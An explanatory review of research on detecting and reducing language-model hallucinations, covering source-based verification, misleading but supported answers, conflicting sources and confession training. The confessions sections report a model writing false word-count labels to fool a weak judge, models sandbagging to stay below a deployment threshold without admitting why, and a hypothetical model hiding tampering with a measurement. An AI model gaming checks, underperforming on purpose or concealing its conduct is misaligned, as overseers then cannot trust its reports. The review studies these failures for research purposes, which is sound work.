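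Probes trained on one model also worked nearly as well on text from others, which suggests that they detect signs of factual error and not just authorship. But they are far too unreliable to replace checking against a source. Even an improved version that also adjusted the model caught only about 70% of the hallucinated details in long answers when it wrongly flagged 10% of the correct ones. The labels, which Claude 4 Sonnet assigned with the help of web searches, were also imperfect. A person agreed with 84% of a sample of 50.

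How well self-evaluation works also varies widely between tasks. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detection methods on 17 datasets. In one, called self-evaluation, the model judges its output true or false, and the score comes from the probability of that verdict. In another, the model states in words or numbers how confident it is. The table gives AUROC as a percentage.

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B, true or false | Llama 3.1 8B, stated confidence | Qwen3 14B, true or false | Qwen3 14B, stated confidence |
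|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 71.6 | 68.5 | 73.9 | 64.4 |
| Answers from retrieved documents | 73.0 | 61.2 | 54.0 | 67.8 |
| Summaries | 63.6 | 55.9 | 61.6 | 54.2 |
| Maths | 79.8 | 66.4 | 81.9 | 58.9 |
| Science | 65.9 | 63.5 | 70.9 | 51.3 |
| Code | 68.7 | 58.8 | 61.6 | 60.5 |
| Use of software tools | 62.9 | 54.5 | 72.1 | 58.9 |
| Multilingual reading | 50.5 | 51.1 | 63.3 | 64.6 |

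The probability of a true-or-false verdict did better than stated confidence in 13 of the 16 comparisons. Both models did best on maths, where they can rework the problem. On other tasks, a good result for one model did not predict a good result for the other. On answers based on retrieved documents, Llama's true-or-false verdicts scored 73.0% and Qwen's only 54.0%, close to guessing.

These figures may overstate how well the weakest methods work. None of the more than 500 scores in the benchmark's main results is below 50%, although a method close to guessing should sometimes score slightly lower, and Phalod found self-checks that scored far lower. This could happen if the benchmark reversed any score below 50%, which would hide cases where a model is more confident in its wrong answers than in its correct ones. GPT-4o-mini also produced the labels, so some apparent mistakes may be labelling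 errors.

There is less evidence from stronger models. In Song's single reviews, Claude Opus 4.6 found only 28.3% of the planted errors, with no source to consult. In the cardiology study, GPT-5.4 recognised most of its own hallucinations, but it could see the guidelines and another verifier had already flagged the claims. The two tasks are too different to compare directly, but the results are consistent with Kumar and colleagues' finding that access to the source can matter more than the choice of judge.

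### Can a model's own report ever be enough?

Mason and Anand (2026) argue in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* that nobody can reliably tell honest answers from plausible inventions by reading a model's text alone. They support this with two theorems, each of which depends on a strong assumption.

One theorem assumes that the model sees only the question. Suppose a user asks what a certain researcher's 2021 study concluded. The proof runs as follows:

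1. In one possible world the study exists, and an honest model should report its conclusion. In another it doesn't exist, and an honest model should decline to answer.
2. The question is the same in both worlds, so the model gives each possible reply the same probability in both.
3. To be honest in both worlds with an error rate of at most ε, the model must give the correct conclusion a probability of at least 1 − ε and must also decline with a probability of at least 1 − ε.
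4. These are different replies, so together their probabilities are at least 2(1 − ε). If ε is below 0.5, the total is more than 1, which is impossible.

The theorem's logic is sound, but it applies best to facts that left no trace in the training data. A real model's behaviour depends on its training data, which depends on the world. If the study exists, the model may have been trained on it, and so may behave differently than it would if the study didn't exist.

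Mason and Anand acknowledge that the theorem's assumption no longer holds when a model has access to a source. A model that can search a reliable collection of papers gets different results in the two worlds and can answer differently in each.

The other theorem concerns whether training can teach a model to do so. It assumes that checking a certain invented answer would take more resources than the supervisor has. The supervisor then sees the same unverified text in both worlds and gives it the same reward, so training doesn't teach the model to behave differently. Adding judges doesn't help if each one sees only what the previous judge passed on, but it can help if a later judge reads the original answer or has access to the retrieved documents.

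A source makes this theorem inapplicable only if the supervisor has the resources to use it. Comparing the library answer with a three-sentence notice takes one call to a verifier, so the theorem's assumption fails in that case. The assumption may hold for a long report with hundreds of claims, or for a citation that nobody can find. The theorem doesn't show how often such cases occur.

Mason and Anand's experiments are more troubling than their theorems. They asked four families of small models how confident they were in their answers to questions that included invented medical syndromes and conference talks. The AUROC was between 0.28 and 0.36, so the models were usually more confident when they were making things up. If this pattern were consistent, a developer could reverse the scores and get an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.72. But a developer can't know in advance whether a model will be more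 confident in its right answers or its wrong ones. In self-checks on Phalod's science questions, three of the five models clearly tended to favor correct answers.

A system can read entropy from the model's calculations without asking the model anything. In tests, entropy had an AUROC of 0.757, and using it to choose which 10% of answers to verify raised accuracy from 75.8% to 81.7%, compared with 79.2% when choosing by length. Entropy was misleading for citations because the models produced invented references with lower entropy than real ones. Looking up the reference works better there, since the result doesn't depend on how confident the model was.

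A text-only self-report can help to decide which answers need checking, although it can't guarantee honesty in every case. The claim that such a report can never be enough is therefore too strong. A verifier with a source can test a claim against something other than the model's own beliefs.

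## When the source text does not settle what is true

Comparing a claim with a source shows whether the source supports it. If the source is right, this is usually enough to check a seating capacity or an opening date. But some questions require a judgement that the source doesn't state, such as how strong the evidence is or what a reader will conclude from a true statement.

### A supported answer that misleads

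Suppose a source reports a small trial of a sleeping drug. People who took the drug slept 12 minutes longer per night, on average, than people who took a placebo, with a 95% confidence interval from −3 to 27 minutes. The interval is roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, and it includes zero, so the drug may do nothing. If it did nothing, about 12% of trials like this one would still find a difference of at least 12 minutes in either direction.

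A user asks whether the drug works, and two models answer.

| Answer | Does the source support it? | Is it true? | What the user probably concludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The drug treats insomnia." | No | Unknown | The drug works |
| "In a trial, people who took the drug slept 12 minutes longer on average than people who took a placebo." | Yes | Yes | The drug works a little |

The first answer goes beyond the text, and a claim-by-claim check should catch it. The second scores 100% because the source supports every claim in it. Although it contains no false statement, it is untruthful because it leaves the user wrongly thinking that the trial found a real effect.

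A better answer would add that the trial was too small to show whether the drug has any effect. Readers can infer this from the interval if they know how to interpret one, but the source does not include the statement itself, so a strict verifier could flag the most useful part of the answer as unsupported.

### Sources that are wrong or out of date

When the source is wrong, the comparison itself works, and the mistake lies in treating "supported" as "true". The false $4 million cost in the library's notice passes for this reason. Fadeeva and colleagues designed a method called FRANQ that keeps the two questions apart. It fills in their formula for the probability that a claim is true as follows:

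1. A small model, AlignScore, estimates how likely it is that the retrieved passages support the claim.
2. In case they do, FRANQ takes the probability that the answering model gave to the claim's words with the passages in view.
3. In case they don't, it removes the passages and recalculates the probability of the same words. This shows how strongly the model would back the claim from memory.
4. It uses labelled examples to convert both figures into probabilities of truth, then weights them by the result of the first step.

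One example is the claim that a bicycle uses handlebars to steer. There is only a 10% chance that the passages support it. The claim has an 80% chance of being true if it is supported and a 90% chance if it isn't, so the estimated probability that it is true is 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.89. A check for support alone would reject the claim even though it is true.

In tests on long answers from four small models, a version of FRANQ was always best at choosing which claims to discard, but the best version varied. One version converts the scores using all the labelled claims together, and another uses supported and unsupported claims separately. On a scale where 0 is no better than discarding claims at random and 1 is perfect, the first scored 0.401 and the second 0.208 for a Gemma model. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the first scored −0.047 and the second 0.184.

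These tests also reveal little about false claims that a source supports. When the researchers replaced the estimate for supported claims with a constant, the score for the smaller Llama model changed only from 0.215 to 0.213. The passages came from Wikipedia, so they probably contained few errors.

In a second test, which addressed wrong sources directly, GPT-4o added plausible errors, such as altered dates, to half of the passages retrieved for short questions. For this test, FRANQ used the model's memory to judge even claims that the passages supported.

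| Method | Score with corrupted passages |
|---|---|
| Support from the passages alone | −0.028 |
| The model's memory alone | 0.412 |
| How much the meaning varies between repeated answers | 0.447 |
| FRANQ, with supported and unsupported claims converted separately | 0.478 |

Checking whether the source supported a claim was useless here. FRANQ did best, but only slightly better than measuring how consistently the model answered, so most of the useful information seems to come from the model's own uncertainty. That uncertainty can't expose an error the model shares with the source. It could also make a correct source look wrong if the source is newer than the model's training data, because the model would assign the new fact a low probability. An independent second source is a more general remedy, though the two sources may disagree.

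### Weighing sources that conflict

Many checks accept a claim if any retrieved document supports it, even if others contradict it. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, instead compare each claim with each document separately and label the document as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant. A claim is in conflict if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. For each claim, they also calculate

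contradicting documents / (supporting documents + contradicting documents)

If three articles report that the sleeping drug works and one reports that it doesn't, the result is 1/4. A FActScore-style check would count the claim that it works as supported.

Current models seem able to detect conflicts. In 93% of 2,293 examples, Gemini 3.5 Flash correctly decided whether there was a conflict. The examples ranged from matters of opinion, such as whether infinite scrolling is good web design, to documents that gave a town's population in different years. Liu and colleagues inspected 50 of the errors and blamed 28 on wrong or outdated labels.

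Getting a model to acknowledge the conflict is harder. GPT-5.4 Mini answered 100 contested questions after being given the conflicting passages, and 51.3% of its claims were in conflict. With the prompt that most strongly emphasized balance, the figure was 50.2%. For Qwen3 32B, that prompt raised the figure from 53.9% to 55.8%.

The formula also counts every document equally, regardless of quality. If nine websites repeat a mistaken press release and one corrects it, the score is a reassuring 0.1 even though the nine are wrong. Someone still has to decide which source deserves more trust, and models can do this poorly even when they have the necessary skill.

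Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, gave six models workplace message threads in which four sources disagreed about a number. In one thread, most sources put customer retention at about 82%, while an analyst reported 49% with a confidence interval from 48.97% to 49.03%. The analyst's sample was too small to produce such a narrow interval. When the models reviewed a claim of this kind alone, they identified the flaw at least 95% of the time. When such a claim appeared in a thread, the five models whose reasoning the researchers could read questioned it in only 12% to 29% of cases. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the interval suspicious but still gave the analyst "significant weight" and estimated 52–55%. Overall, adding impossible statistics to a source increased its influence about 74% as much as adding valid ones.

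The researchers then gave the models a checklist of the exact flaws to look for. They conclude that this produced general scepticism, because models that trusted the impossible statistics less also trusted the valid ones less. For two models, however, reliance fell more for impossible statistics than for valid ones. On a scale from 0 (following the other sources) to 1 (following the analyst), GPT-5.4's reliance fell by 0.22 for impossible statistics and 0.04 for valid ones, and Claude Opus 4.5's fell by 0.39 and 0.18. For the three models that responded least, the checklist barely reduced reliance on impossible statistics or even increased it.

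A developer could have the model review each source in a separate call before it compares them, since it detects the flaw when given the source alone. But the models also criticised every valid claim in those reviews, so a review would have to identify a specific error, and a separate check would have to confirm it.

### Words that overstate the evidence

"May be associated with" can become "causes" without any change to the names or numbers. A claim check can miss this if the splitter drops the cautious word, or if the verifier accepts the stronger claim because the topic and facts match.

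Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, found that models often change how certain a claim sounds when they are only supposed to reword a text. In one example, a radiology report gave lung disease as a possible cause of an abnormality, and the model's paraphrase stated it as the cause. Across five models and four rewriting tasks, average rates of changed certainty ranged from 30% to 49%, and most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased medical sentences, 20% became more certain after one round and 40% after five.

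Scientific summaries show a related problem. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, looked for three changes that broaden a finding:

- A result about a specific group becomes a general statement, such as "the drug helps people with insomnia".
- The past tense becomes the present, so "slept longer" becomes "sleep longer".
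- A description becomes a recommendation, such as "doctors should prescribe the drug".

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained at least one of these broader forms. They appeared in 46 of DeepSeek's summaries, and in 87 when the prompt told the model to avoid inaccuracies. The same instruction reduced Claude 3.5 Sonnet's count from 31 to 24, so telling a model to be accurate isn't a dependable fix.

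The two studies had conflicting results for another easy remedy, making the model's choice of words less random. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a broadened conclusion were 76% lower at the least random setting. Belem and colleagues found that always choosing the most probable word increased changes in certainty. The studies used different models and measures, so developers would have to test this on their own systems.

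A more promising fix is to compare the original wording with the new wording and judge only which is more certain. Belem and colleagues chose this method after finding that older classifiers, which scored each text alone, missed small shifts. The list from Peters and Chin-Yee also gives a verifier specific changes to look for, but finding one of them doesn't show whether the evidence justifies the stronger wording, because a broad conclusion is sometimes correct.

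Even a perfect comparison depends on which part of the source the verifier reads. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) reports that, in some fields, a model rated a paper's main result as stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion. The study used one model and a small set of journals, but many search tools retrieve only abstracts.

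### True statements that suggest a false link

If the library replaced its manager in March and complaints fell in April, a writer can put the two facts next to each other and leave readers to infer that the new manager caused the drop. Splitting the text into separate claims could preserve an explicit "because", but the list of claims will not include a causal link that the writer only implied by placing the facts together.

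Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built a test around this weakness. They split 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes into events and had a model retell each summary's events in a different order. In their example, a man is violent towards his partner, who then leaves and goes out with someone else. In the reordered version, he seems to become violent because she went out with someone else.

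FActScore, using GPT-4o-mini, had an AUROC of 0.505 at telling accurate summaries from reordered ones. The same model did better when it judged whole summaries, but reached only 0.642. The reordered summaries are partly false because they put events in the wrong order, but that error disappears once each event becomes a separate claim.

To fix this, Zheng and colleagues added a check that events occur in the same order as in the source. Their method improved on earlier claim-by-claim methods by more than 8%, which makes it roughly as good as the whole-text judge. It wouldn't help with the library manager example, because those events are in the right order and only the implied cause is wrong.

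The difficulty seems to be general. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion guaranteeing that splitting a claim preserves its truth. Even a method that preserved truth might lose what the original wording implied.

### What the answer leaves out

The answer about the sleeping drug misleads by omission, as can a political claim. *QUANTEMP* (V, Anand and colleagues, 2024) includes the claim that US families earning $86,000 would pay an average of $794 more tax under a Republican plan. A verifier that looks for the $794 figure will find it in the evidence, but the figure applies to only 8 million of nearly 122 million lower- and middle-income households.

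Judges are much better at detecting what an answer adds than what it omits. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested eight judge designs on clinical notes, each paired with a clean version. The designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. Guessing would score 0.5. The best design included an explicit question about completeness and averaged eight judgements, yet it scored only 0.68 on omissions of critical facts.

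Splitting the trial report into claims would show that the interval is missing, but the list of claims might also include the name of the hospital, and it takes judgement to decide which of the two matters.

Professional fact-checkers include this judgement in their verdicts. According to the label definitions in *Recon, Answer, Verify* (2025), the website PolitiFact rates a statement "true" only if it is accurate and nothing significant is missing. "Half true" includes statements that leave out important details. The answer about 12 extra minutes would therefore not be rated "true", although every claim in it is correct.

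### Sub-questions for what a claim implies

One way to catch implications and omissions is to turn them into separate questions. *Generating Literal and Implied Subquestions to Fact-check Complex Claims* (Chen, Sriram and colleagues, 2022) introduced ClaimDecomp, a dataset built for this purpose from 1,200 political claims that PolitiFact had checked. Annotators read each claim and the fact-checkers' explanation of their verdict, then wrote the yes-or-no questions that the explanation answered.

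One Facebook post said that Nancy Pelosi had bought $1.25 million of Tesla shares the day before Joe Biden ordered all federal vehicles to be electric. Some of the questions for checking this claim follow directly from its wording, such as whether the order covered all federal vehicles. Another asks whether the purchase was improper insider trading, which the post never mentions but readers would infer.

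A sample of 100 claims had about two literal questions and one implied question per claim. Chen and colleagues sorted the implied questions by the knowledge needed to think of them.

| Knowledge needed | Share | Example of an implied question |
|---|---|---|
| The subject | 38.8% | Did Obama's election cause the fall in share prices that followed? |
| The background | 37.6% | Does voting by post carry a greater risk of fraud? |
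| The speaker's meaning | 16.5% | Was the share purchase insider trading? |
| Statistics | 7.1% | Does the US have the highest rate of gun deaths, or only the highest number? |

A 3-billion-parameter T5 model from before 2022, trained to write these questions, recovered 74% of the literal ones and 18% of the implied ones when given only the claim and its context. When also given the fact-checkers' explanation, it recovered 95% and 50%. A current model would probably do better, but it may still have trouble with implied questions, because a new claim doesn't come with an expert's explanation of what is wrong with it.

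The answers also have to be combined sensibly. Chen and colleagues predicted PolitiFact's six-level rating from the share of questions answered "yes". On 50 claims, their predictions were off by about one level on average, while random guesses were off by 1.7. Some of the errors came from giving every question equal weight.

The drug example shows why. There was a placebo-controlled trial and the drug group did sleep 12 minutes longer, so the answer to both literal questions is yes. The trial does not show that the drug works, so the answer to the implied question is no. Two yes answers out of three rate as "mostly true" on this scale. Letting a "no" on the implied question override the other answers would prevent that rating, but the system would first have to recognise that the implied question is the decisive one.

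### Where careful readers disagree

Some questions have no agreed answer. Even if a larger trial confirmed the 12 minutes, doctors might still disagree about whether the drug is worthwhile. An answer key fails here because it marks one reasonable view as an error.

*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) accounts for such cases in its labels for 660 summaries. "Benign" means that the summary clearly adds something to the source, but common knowledge or reasoning supports the addition and readers would accept it. "Questionable" means that people may reasonably differ on whether a passage is a hallucination. Everything else that departs from the source is "unwanted".

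The annotators, most of them specialists in detecting hallucinations, agreed fairly well on clear cases. Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level, was 0.748 for summaries that were either consistent or unwanted. It fell to 0.58 when "questionable" was included as a third category and benign cases were counted as consistent. Both figures were measured after a round of discussion, before which agreement was sometimes as low as 0.

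The choice of which categories to count changes how models compare. The table gives the share of summaries with a hallucination under each rule.

| Model | Unwanted only | Plus questionable | Plus benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.3% | 52.5% | 65.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49.2% | 62.3% | 83.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 70.5% | 75.4% | 83.6% |

Claude and Qwen have the same hallucination rate if unwanted, questionable and benign content all count. The gap is 13 points if benign additions are excluded, and 21 points if only unwanted content counts. The rates are high because Bao and colleagues chose summaries on which automatic detectors disagreed. The best detector reached a balanced accuracy of only 58%, but that test counted "questionable" summaries as hallucinations, so detectors had to give a yes or no on cases that the annotators considered debatable.

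Other datasets show similar disagreement for different reasons. Seo and colleagues sorted the ambiguous items they found in fact-checking benchmarks, and the largest groups involved incomplete or indirect evidence (38%) and wording with more than one meaning (30%). Another 20% depended on outside knowledge, such as knowing that "Red Devils" means Manchester United. OpenAI's o1 had a macro-F1 of 9.4% on these items. A low score was likely because the researchers had found the items by looking for cases where strong models disagreed with the labels.

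In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), annotators found too little evidence to judge 29.2% of 1,913 claims and considered another 9.1% impossible to evaluate, for example because they were opinions. A check that allows only "true" and "false" would force a guess on more than a third of these claims. *VISTA* (2025) found that older datasets mark too many items as verifiable. In 86.7% of the cases where its annotators disagreed with the original labels, they judged an item unverifiable that the dataset had marked as verifiable.

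Developers can partly fix this by keeping annotators' disagreements in the data. *VeriTrail* (2025) had annotators report when they were unsure, and agreement fell to 0.38 on claims where at least one annotator was unsure. It suggests recording the distribution of labels as well as a single verdict. Developers could then train a verifier to return "disputed" and score it on whether people do dispute the claim. Low agreement doesn't always mean the judgement is hard, though. The contractors who checked claims for George and Stuhlmüller may have disagreed so often because they lacked expertise.

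### Whether better judges or criteria can close the gap

Human disagreement can also make models look worse than they are. *DeepFact* (2026) asked experts to judge 30 cases where its verifier disagreed with the labels in an expert-written dataset, without telling them which verdict was the verifier's. The experts agreed with the verifier in 28 cases. They could use search engines and language models, so their judgements weren't fully independent of AI, but the result still suggests that many of the verifier's apparent errors were errors in the labels.

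Models can also match people on some questions of nuance. In the study of certainty, 129 people compared pairs of texts and agreed only weakly, with an alpha of about 0.25. GPT-5.4 Mini's judgements correlated with the group's average view at 0.47, compared with 0.34 for a typical individual. A model may therefore be a better guide than a single annotator to how readers in general will take a sentence. But the group could still be wrong about what the evidence justifies.

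Examples labelled by people also seem to help. FaithJudge, the method in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), shows the judge how people labelled other summaries of the same article. With this method, GPT-4o reached a balanced accuracy of 79.5% on FaithBench, compared with 56.3% in the original test, and o3-mini reached 84.0%. The two tests may have handled borderline labels differently. Also, a new article has no labelled summaries to show the judge.

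Asking a capable model whether a text would mislead gives uneven results. *FACTWASH* (2026) tested this on notes that an AI system writes for its own later use, which can turn hearsay into fact. On deliberately tricky wording, the model caught nearly twice as many bad notes as the paper's own filter. On notes from a real system, it missed 14 of the 20 that a person had flagged. The prompt asked whether a note would mislead, but the model's explanations show that it checked whether the "core fact" survived. Moving from Claude Haiku 4.5 to Sonnet 5 narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

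*RCMN* (2026) found a similar split with messages from public debate. Models could often tell how readers would interpret a message, but were less reliable at identifying how it misled them, especially when it did so by omission. The models saw only the claim and some context, not the full evidence, so part of that failure was unavoidable.

Written criteria can specify in advance which missing details a verifier should look for. The instructions in *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (2026) define missing context with the example of an article that calls a drug effective in trials but leaves out that the trial had 30 participants, lasted two weeks and was paid for by the manufacturer. With this list, a verifier only has to look for the trial's size, length and funding, rather than decide for itself what might matter.

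When a judgement is purely arithmetic, a program can make it instead of the language model. *SoK* describes VeriFin, which compares financial claims with companies' official filings and uses a logic solver for the final check. VeriFin accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while the comparison methods accepted between 6 and 92.

Both approaches could help check the answer about the sleeping drug. An expert could write a criterion that an answer reporting a trial's effect must also give the confidence interval and say whether it includes zero. A program could then compare −3 and 27 with zero, and the answer that omitted the interval would fail. Someone who knew that intervals matter would have to write the criterion, and it would not settle whether 12 more minutes of sleep are worth taking a drug for.

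## Training models to check and report on their own answers

Developers can train a model to check its answers instead of relying on a prompt. The training reward depends on whether the model judged itself correctly, so something has to verify that judgment. In maths, a program can compare the answer with a known result. Most other questions have no answer key, so another model has to score the self-report, and that model can be wrong.

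### Training with an answer key

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, only to judge their own solutions to maths problems. Each round of training has five steps:

1. The model writes several solutions to each problem.
2. A program compares each final answer with the reference answer and labels the solution correct or incorrect.
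3. The system discards malformed solutions, along with every problem that the model got wrong each time. From the rest, it picks equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions.
4. The model sees a problem with one of its solutions and judges whether the solution is correct.
5. It earns a reward if its judgement matches the program's label.

The equal numbers in step 3 stop the model from earning an easy reward by always giving the more common verdict. The reward does not depend on solving problems. For comparison, Chen and colleagues trained the same models in the usual way, with a reward for correct answers. The table gives each model's average results on six maths benchmarks and its accuracy at judging solutions written by a DeepSeek model.

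| Model size | Trained to | Problems solved | Tokens per answer | Accuracy as a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Solve | 20.2% | 1,604 | 46.0% |
| 1.5B | Check | 21.7% | 1,227 | 62.3% |
| 3B | Solve | 28.5% | 3,273 | 55.2% |
| 3B | Check | 29.5% | 1,936 | 65.7% |
| 7B | Solve | 38.9% | 4,458 | 68.8% |
| 7B | Check | 38.4% | 1,152 | 69.5% |

The models trained only to check solved about as many problems as those trained to solve, and wrote much shorter answers. Chen and colleagues think that the models trained to check detect real errors sooner and use less text on checks that change nothing. To test this, they had GPT-4.1 insert mistakes into partial solutions to 1,545 problems and asked the models to continue from there, a design similar to that of Tsui's blind-spot experiments. The model trained to check recovered from the mistakes more often than the one trained to solve.

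Some of the gains are less general than the averages suggest. On the 2025 AIME, a hard school competition, the 7B model solved 11.7% of problems after learning to check and 18.1% after learning to solve. Learning to solve also raised the 7B model's accuracy as a judge from 64.5% to 68.8%, nearly as much as learning to check did, so the paper's conclusion that learning to solve doesn't teach a model to check holds only for the two smaller models.

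Models trained alternately on solving problems and checking answers solved more problems than models trained on solving alone, at every model size. For the 7B model, average accuracy rose from 38.9% to 40.3%. Training on checking also made the models' verdicts useful for choosing among several solutions. Adding the 1.5B model's own verdicts to a majority vote on the MATH500 benchmark raised accuracy from 55.2% to 56.4% after training on checking, but lowered it from 54.2% to 53.0% after training on solving.

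This training is possible in maths because a program can label thousands of solutions with little effort and almost no errors. No program can do the same for a question such as whether a summary of a medical trial is misleading. Even in maths, step 3 removes the problems that the model always gets wrong. Some of these are too hard for the model, but any that it always gets wrong because of a firm misconception would be removed too. The training therefore mostly teaches a model to catch mistakes that it makes only some of the time. Chen and colleagues tested only small models, and only on maths, so the method may work differently for larger models or other subjects.

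### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a training method that needs no answer key. After the model has answered, a system message (an instruction from the developer, not the user) asks for a "confession", a report with three parts:

1. A list of every objective that the answer should have met, including those the user didn't state.
2. A judgement, with reasons, on whether the answer met each objective.
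3. A list of uncertainties, ambiguities and difficult judgement calls.

The first two parts of the report resemble a rubric that the model writes and applies to its own answer. A separate reward model then scores the report on whether it lists all the objectives, judges the answer accurately and covers the uncertainties. This score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated on a task keeps any reward it got by cheating and gets more for admitting it.

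OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way. According to the ML Safety Newsletter, the confession step applied to 25% of the training.

In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a letter from a famous chef who is trying a new sport, with sentences that alternate between 12 and 18 words. In its reasoning, the model writes that exact counts are hard to guarantee and that it should approximate. It then puts "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence of the letter, whatever the real count. In the confession, it reports that it described the sport as asked but did not comply with the word counts, because the first sentence doesn't appear to have 12 words.

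The false labels were a trick the model had learned in training. OpenAI had deliberately used a judge that was bad at counting to grade both the answers and the confessions. As training went on, the judge caught fewer of the letters with wrong counts, but the confessions became more accurate, and by the end the model admitted nearly all of its failures. A judge that can't reliably check the counts in a whole letter can still confirm that one sentence is too short when the confession points to it.

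This is strong evidence that a weak judge can train a model to report honestly on a task where the model can easily recheck its work. The model can recount the words in a sentence, and it already had reason to doubt its counts. When it remembers a false date as true, it has no easy way to recheck the date and no reason to doubt it.

### What the 4.4% measures

OpenAI's main result is that, averaged over its tests, the model failed to comply and then did not admit it in 4.4% of cases. That percentage includes cases where the model did nothing wrong. Calculating the miss rate, which is the share of failures the model did not admit, also requires knowing how often the model failed.

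| Cases in which the model failed | Unadmitted failures, as a share of all cases | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.4% | 44% |
| 25% | 4.4% | about 18% |
| 50% | 4.4% | about 9% |

The tests were designed to provoke bad behaviour, so failures were probably common and the miss rate therefore low. But the 4.4% can't be applied to ordinary use, because a model that failed in only 3% of cases would score below 4.4% even if it never admitted a failure.

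The average also combines very different failures: scheming, cheating, breaking instructions and hallucination. The newsletter mentions invented answers about obscure facts and cheating on impossible problems. A model that cheats can usually describe what it did, but one that invents a fact may have no sign that anything is wrong, so the average is a poor guide to how often a model would admit a factual hallucination.

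In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked at what the training changed, using a newer and somewhat better training run. A separate judge sorted the confessions into five groups, from naming the bad behaviour as a failed objective to denying that it had happened. When the model had done nothing wrong, its confessions were mostly right even before training. When it had misbehaved, training mainly led it to name the behaviour as a failure more often instead of saying it was unsure. That makes the confessions more useful, but it could come from more thorough checking as well as from greater honesty.

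After training, results appeared to get worse on one test, which measured sandbagging (deliberately doing badly). In this test, the model was told that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. The trained model often admitted to submitting wrong answers, but not that it had done so to stay below the limit. Barak and colleagues describe most of these cases as borderline. They still matter to developers, because the motive distinguishes sandbagging from a poor result.

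### Why honesty might be the easiest way to earn the reward

If a model can fool a judge with a bad answer, it could presumably also fool the judge with a bad confession. Barak and colleagues accept this but argue that the odds are different. In their example, a model given a hard programming task has a 10% chance of writing code that really passes the tests and a 50% chance of fooling the judge with a trick. Training encourages the trick because it has the higher expected reward.

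For the confession, the model can deny the trick or admit it. Suppose that a denial also fools the judge half the time. Admitting the trick is much easier than solving the original task, because the model can show exactly how it cheated. Honesty pays better whenever

P(judge accepts a true admission) > P(judge accepts a false denial)

which here means that the judge has to accept true admissions more than 50% of the time. That seems likely for an obvious trick, since checking one specific admission is easier than searching a whole answer for faults.

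Confessing can also be riskier for the model than staying silent. A commenter on Barak and colleagues' post imagined a model that has subtly tampered with a measurement. The judge has only a 0.1% chance of noticing the tampering on its own, but if the model explains what it did, there is a 5% chance that the judge misunderstands and marks the confession as inaccurate. The model then does better by not mentioning the tampering, perhaps while admitting a few trivial faults to look thorough.

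In a reply, the confessions project said it was exploring both judges with more computing power and a heavy penalty for leaving out any tampering. With the commenter's figures, that penalty would have to be more than 50 times the penalty for a misunderstood admission (5% divided by 0.1%). The project also pointed out that a model can learn to mention every difficult judgement call, even when neither it nor the judge knows the right answer. Mentioning these calls is probably the best use of the third part of the confession, since the model only has to recognise that a question is hard.

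### When the model does not know it is wrong

The argument assumes that the model can recognize its own errors. Suppose that a model makes 100 factual claims of a certain kind, that 70 are true, and that it can't tell which. Even if the judge knew every answer, the model would get the highest reward by reporting all 100 as accurate, since it would be right 70 times. It would then sincerely report 30 false claims as accurate.

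A judge with the correct answers could at least reward the model for listing its mistaken claims as uncertain. But confession training doesn't require labels showing whether an answer is right. If the judge has no source and makes the same mistake as the model, it will reward the model for reporting a false claim as accurate, which can make the model more confident in the error.

In OpenAI's own analysis, almost all the missed admissions came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. OpenAI presents this as reassuring, since it means the model was rarely trying to mislead anyone. It is less reassuring for someone who wants to catch factual errors, because the method fails in the same cases as ordinary self-evaluation.

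*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) helps separate falsehoods a model can recognise from those it can't. The study used Chinese models trained to avoid or misrepresent subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The models sometimes answer the same questions correctly, so they evidently have much of the knowledge that their false answers contradict.

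The researchers chose 90 questions that often produced false answers from Qwen3-32B, and collected more than 1,500 facts to score the answers against. They had two Qwen3 models judge their own answers in two ways. In the "confession" version, they followed up by asking the model whether it had made any inaccurate or biased statements in its last response. In the "classification" version, they presented the answer as another model's work.

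With the classification prompt, the censored models did nearly as well as GPT-4.1 mini, which doesn't have the same censorship. The researchers infer that most of the remaining mistakes came from limited ability or ambiguous answers, not from censorship. The comparison is demanding because the facts used for scoring came from GPT-4.1 mini's own answers, although another model had checked them. The test left out answers that the scoring measures disagreed about, which probably made the task easier than it would be in practice.

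The confession prompt worked less well. Qwen3-32B still detected many of its false answers, but it also raised more false alarms. The smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, reported errors more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones. A model can therefore detect a falsehood but still report it badly when asked about its own conduct. Training in honest reporting might help with these cases, but it can't supply knowledge that a model lacks.

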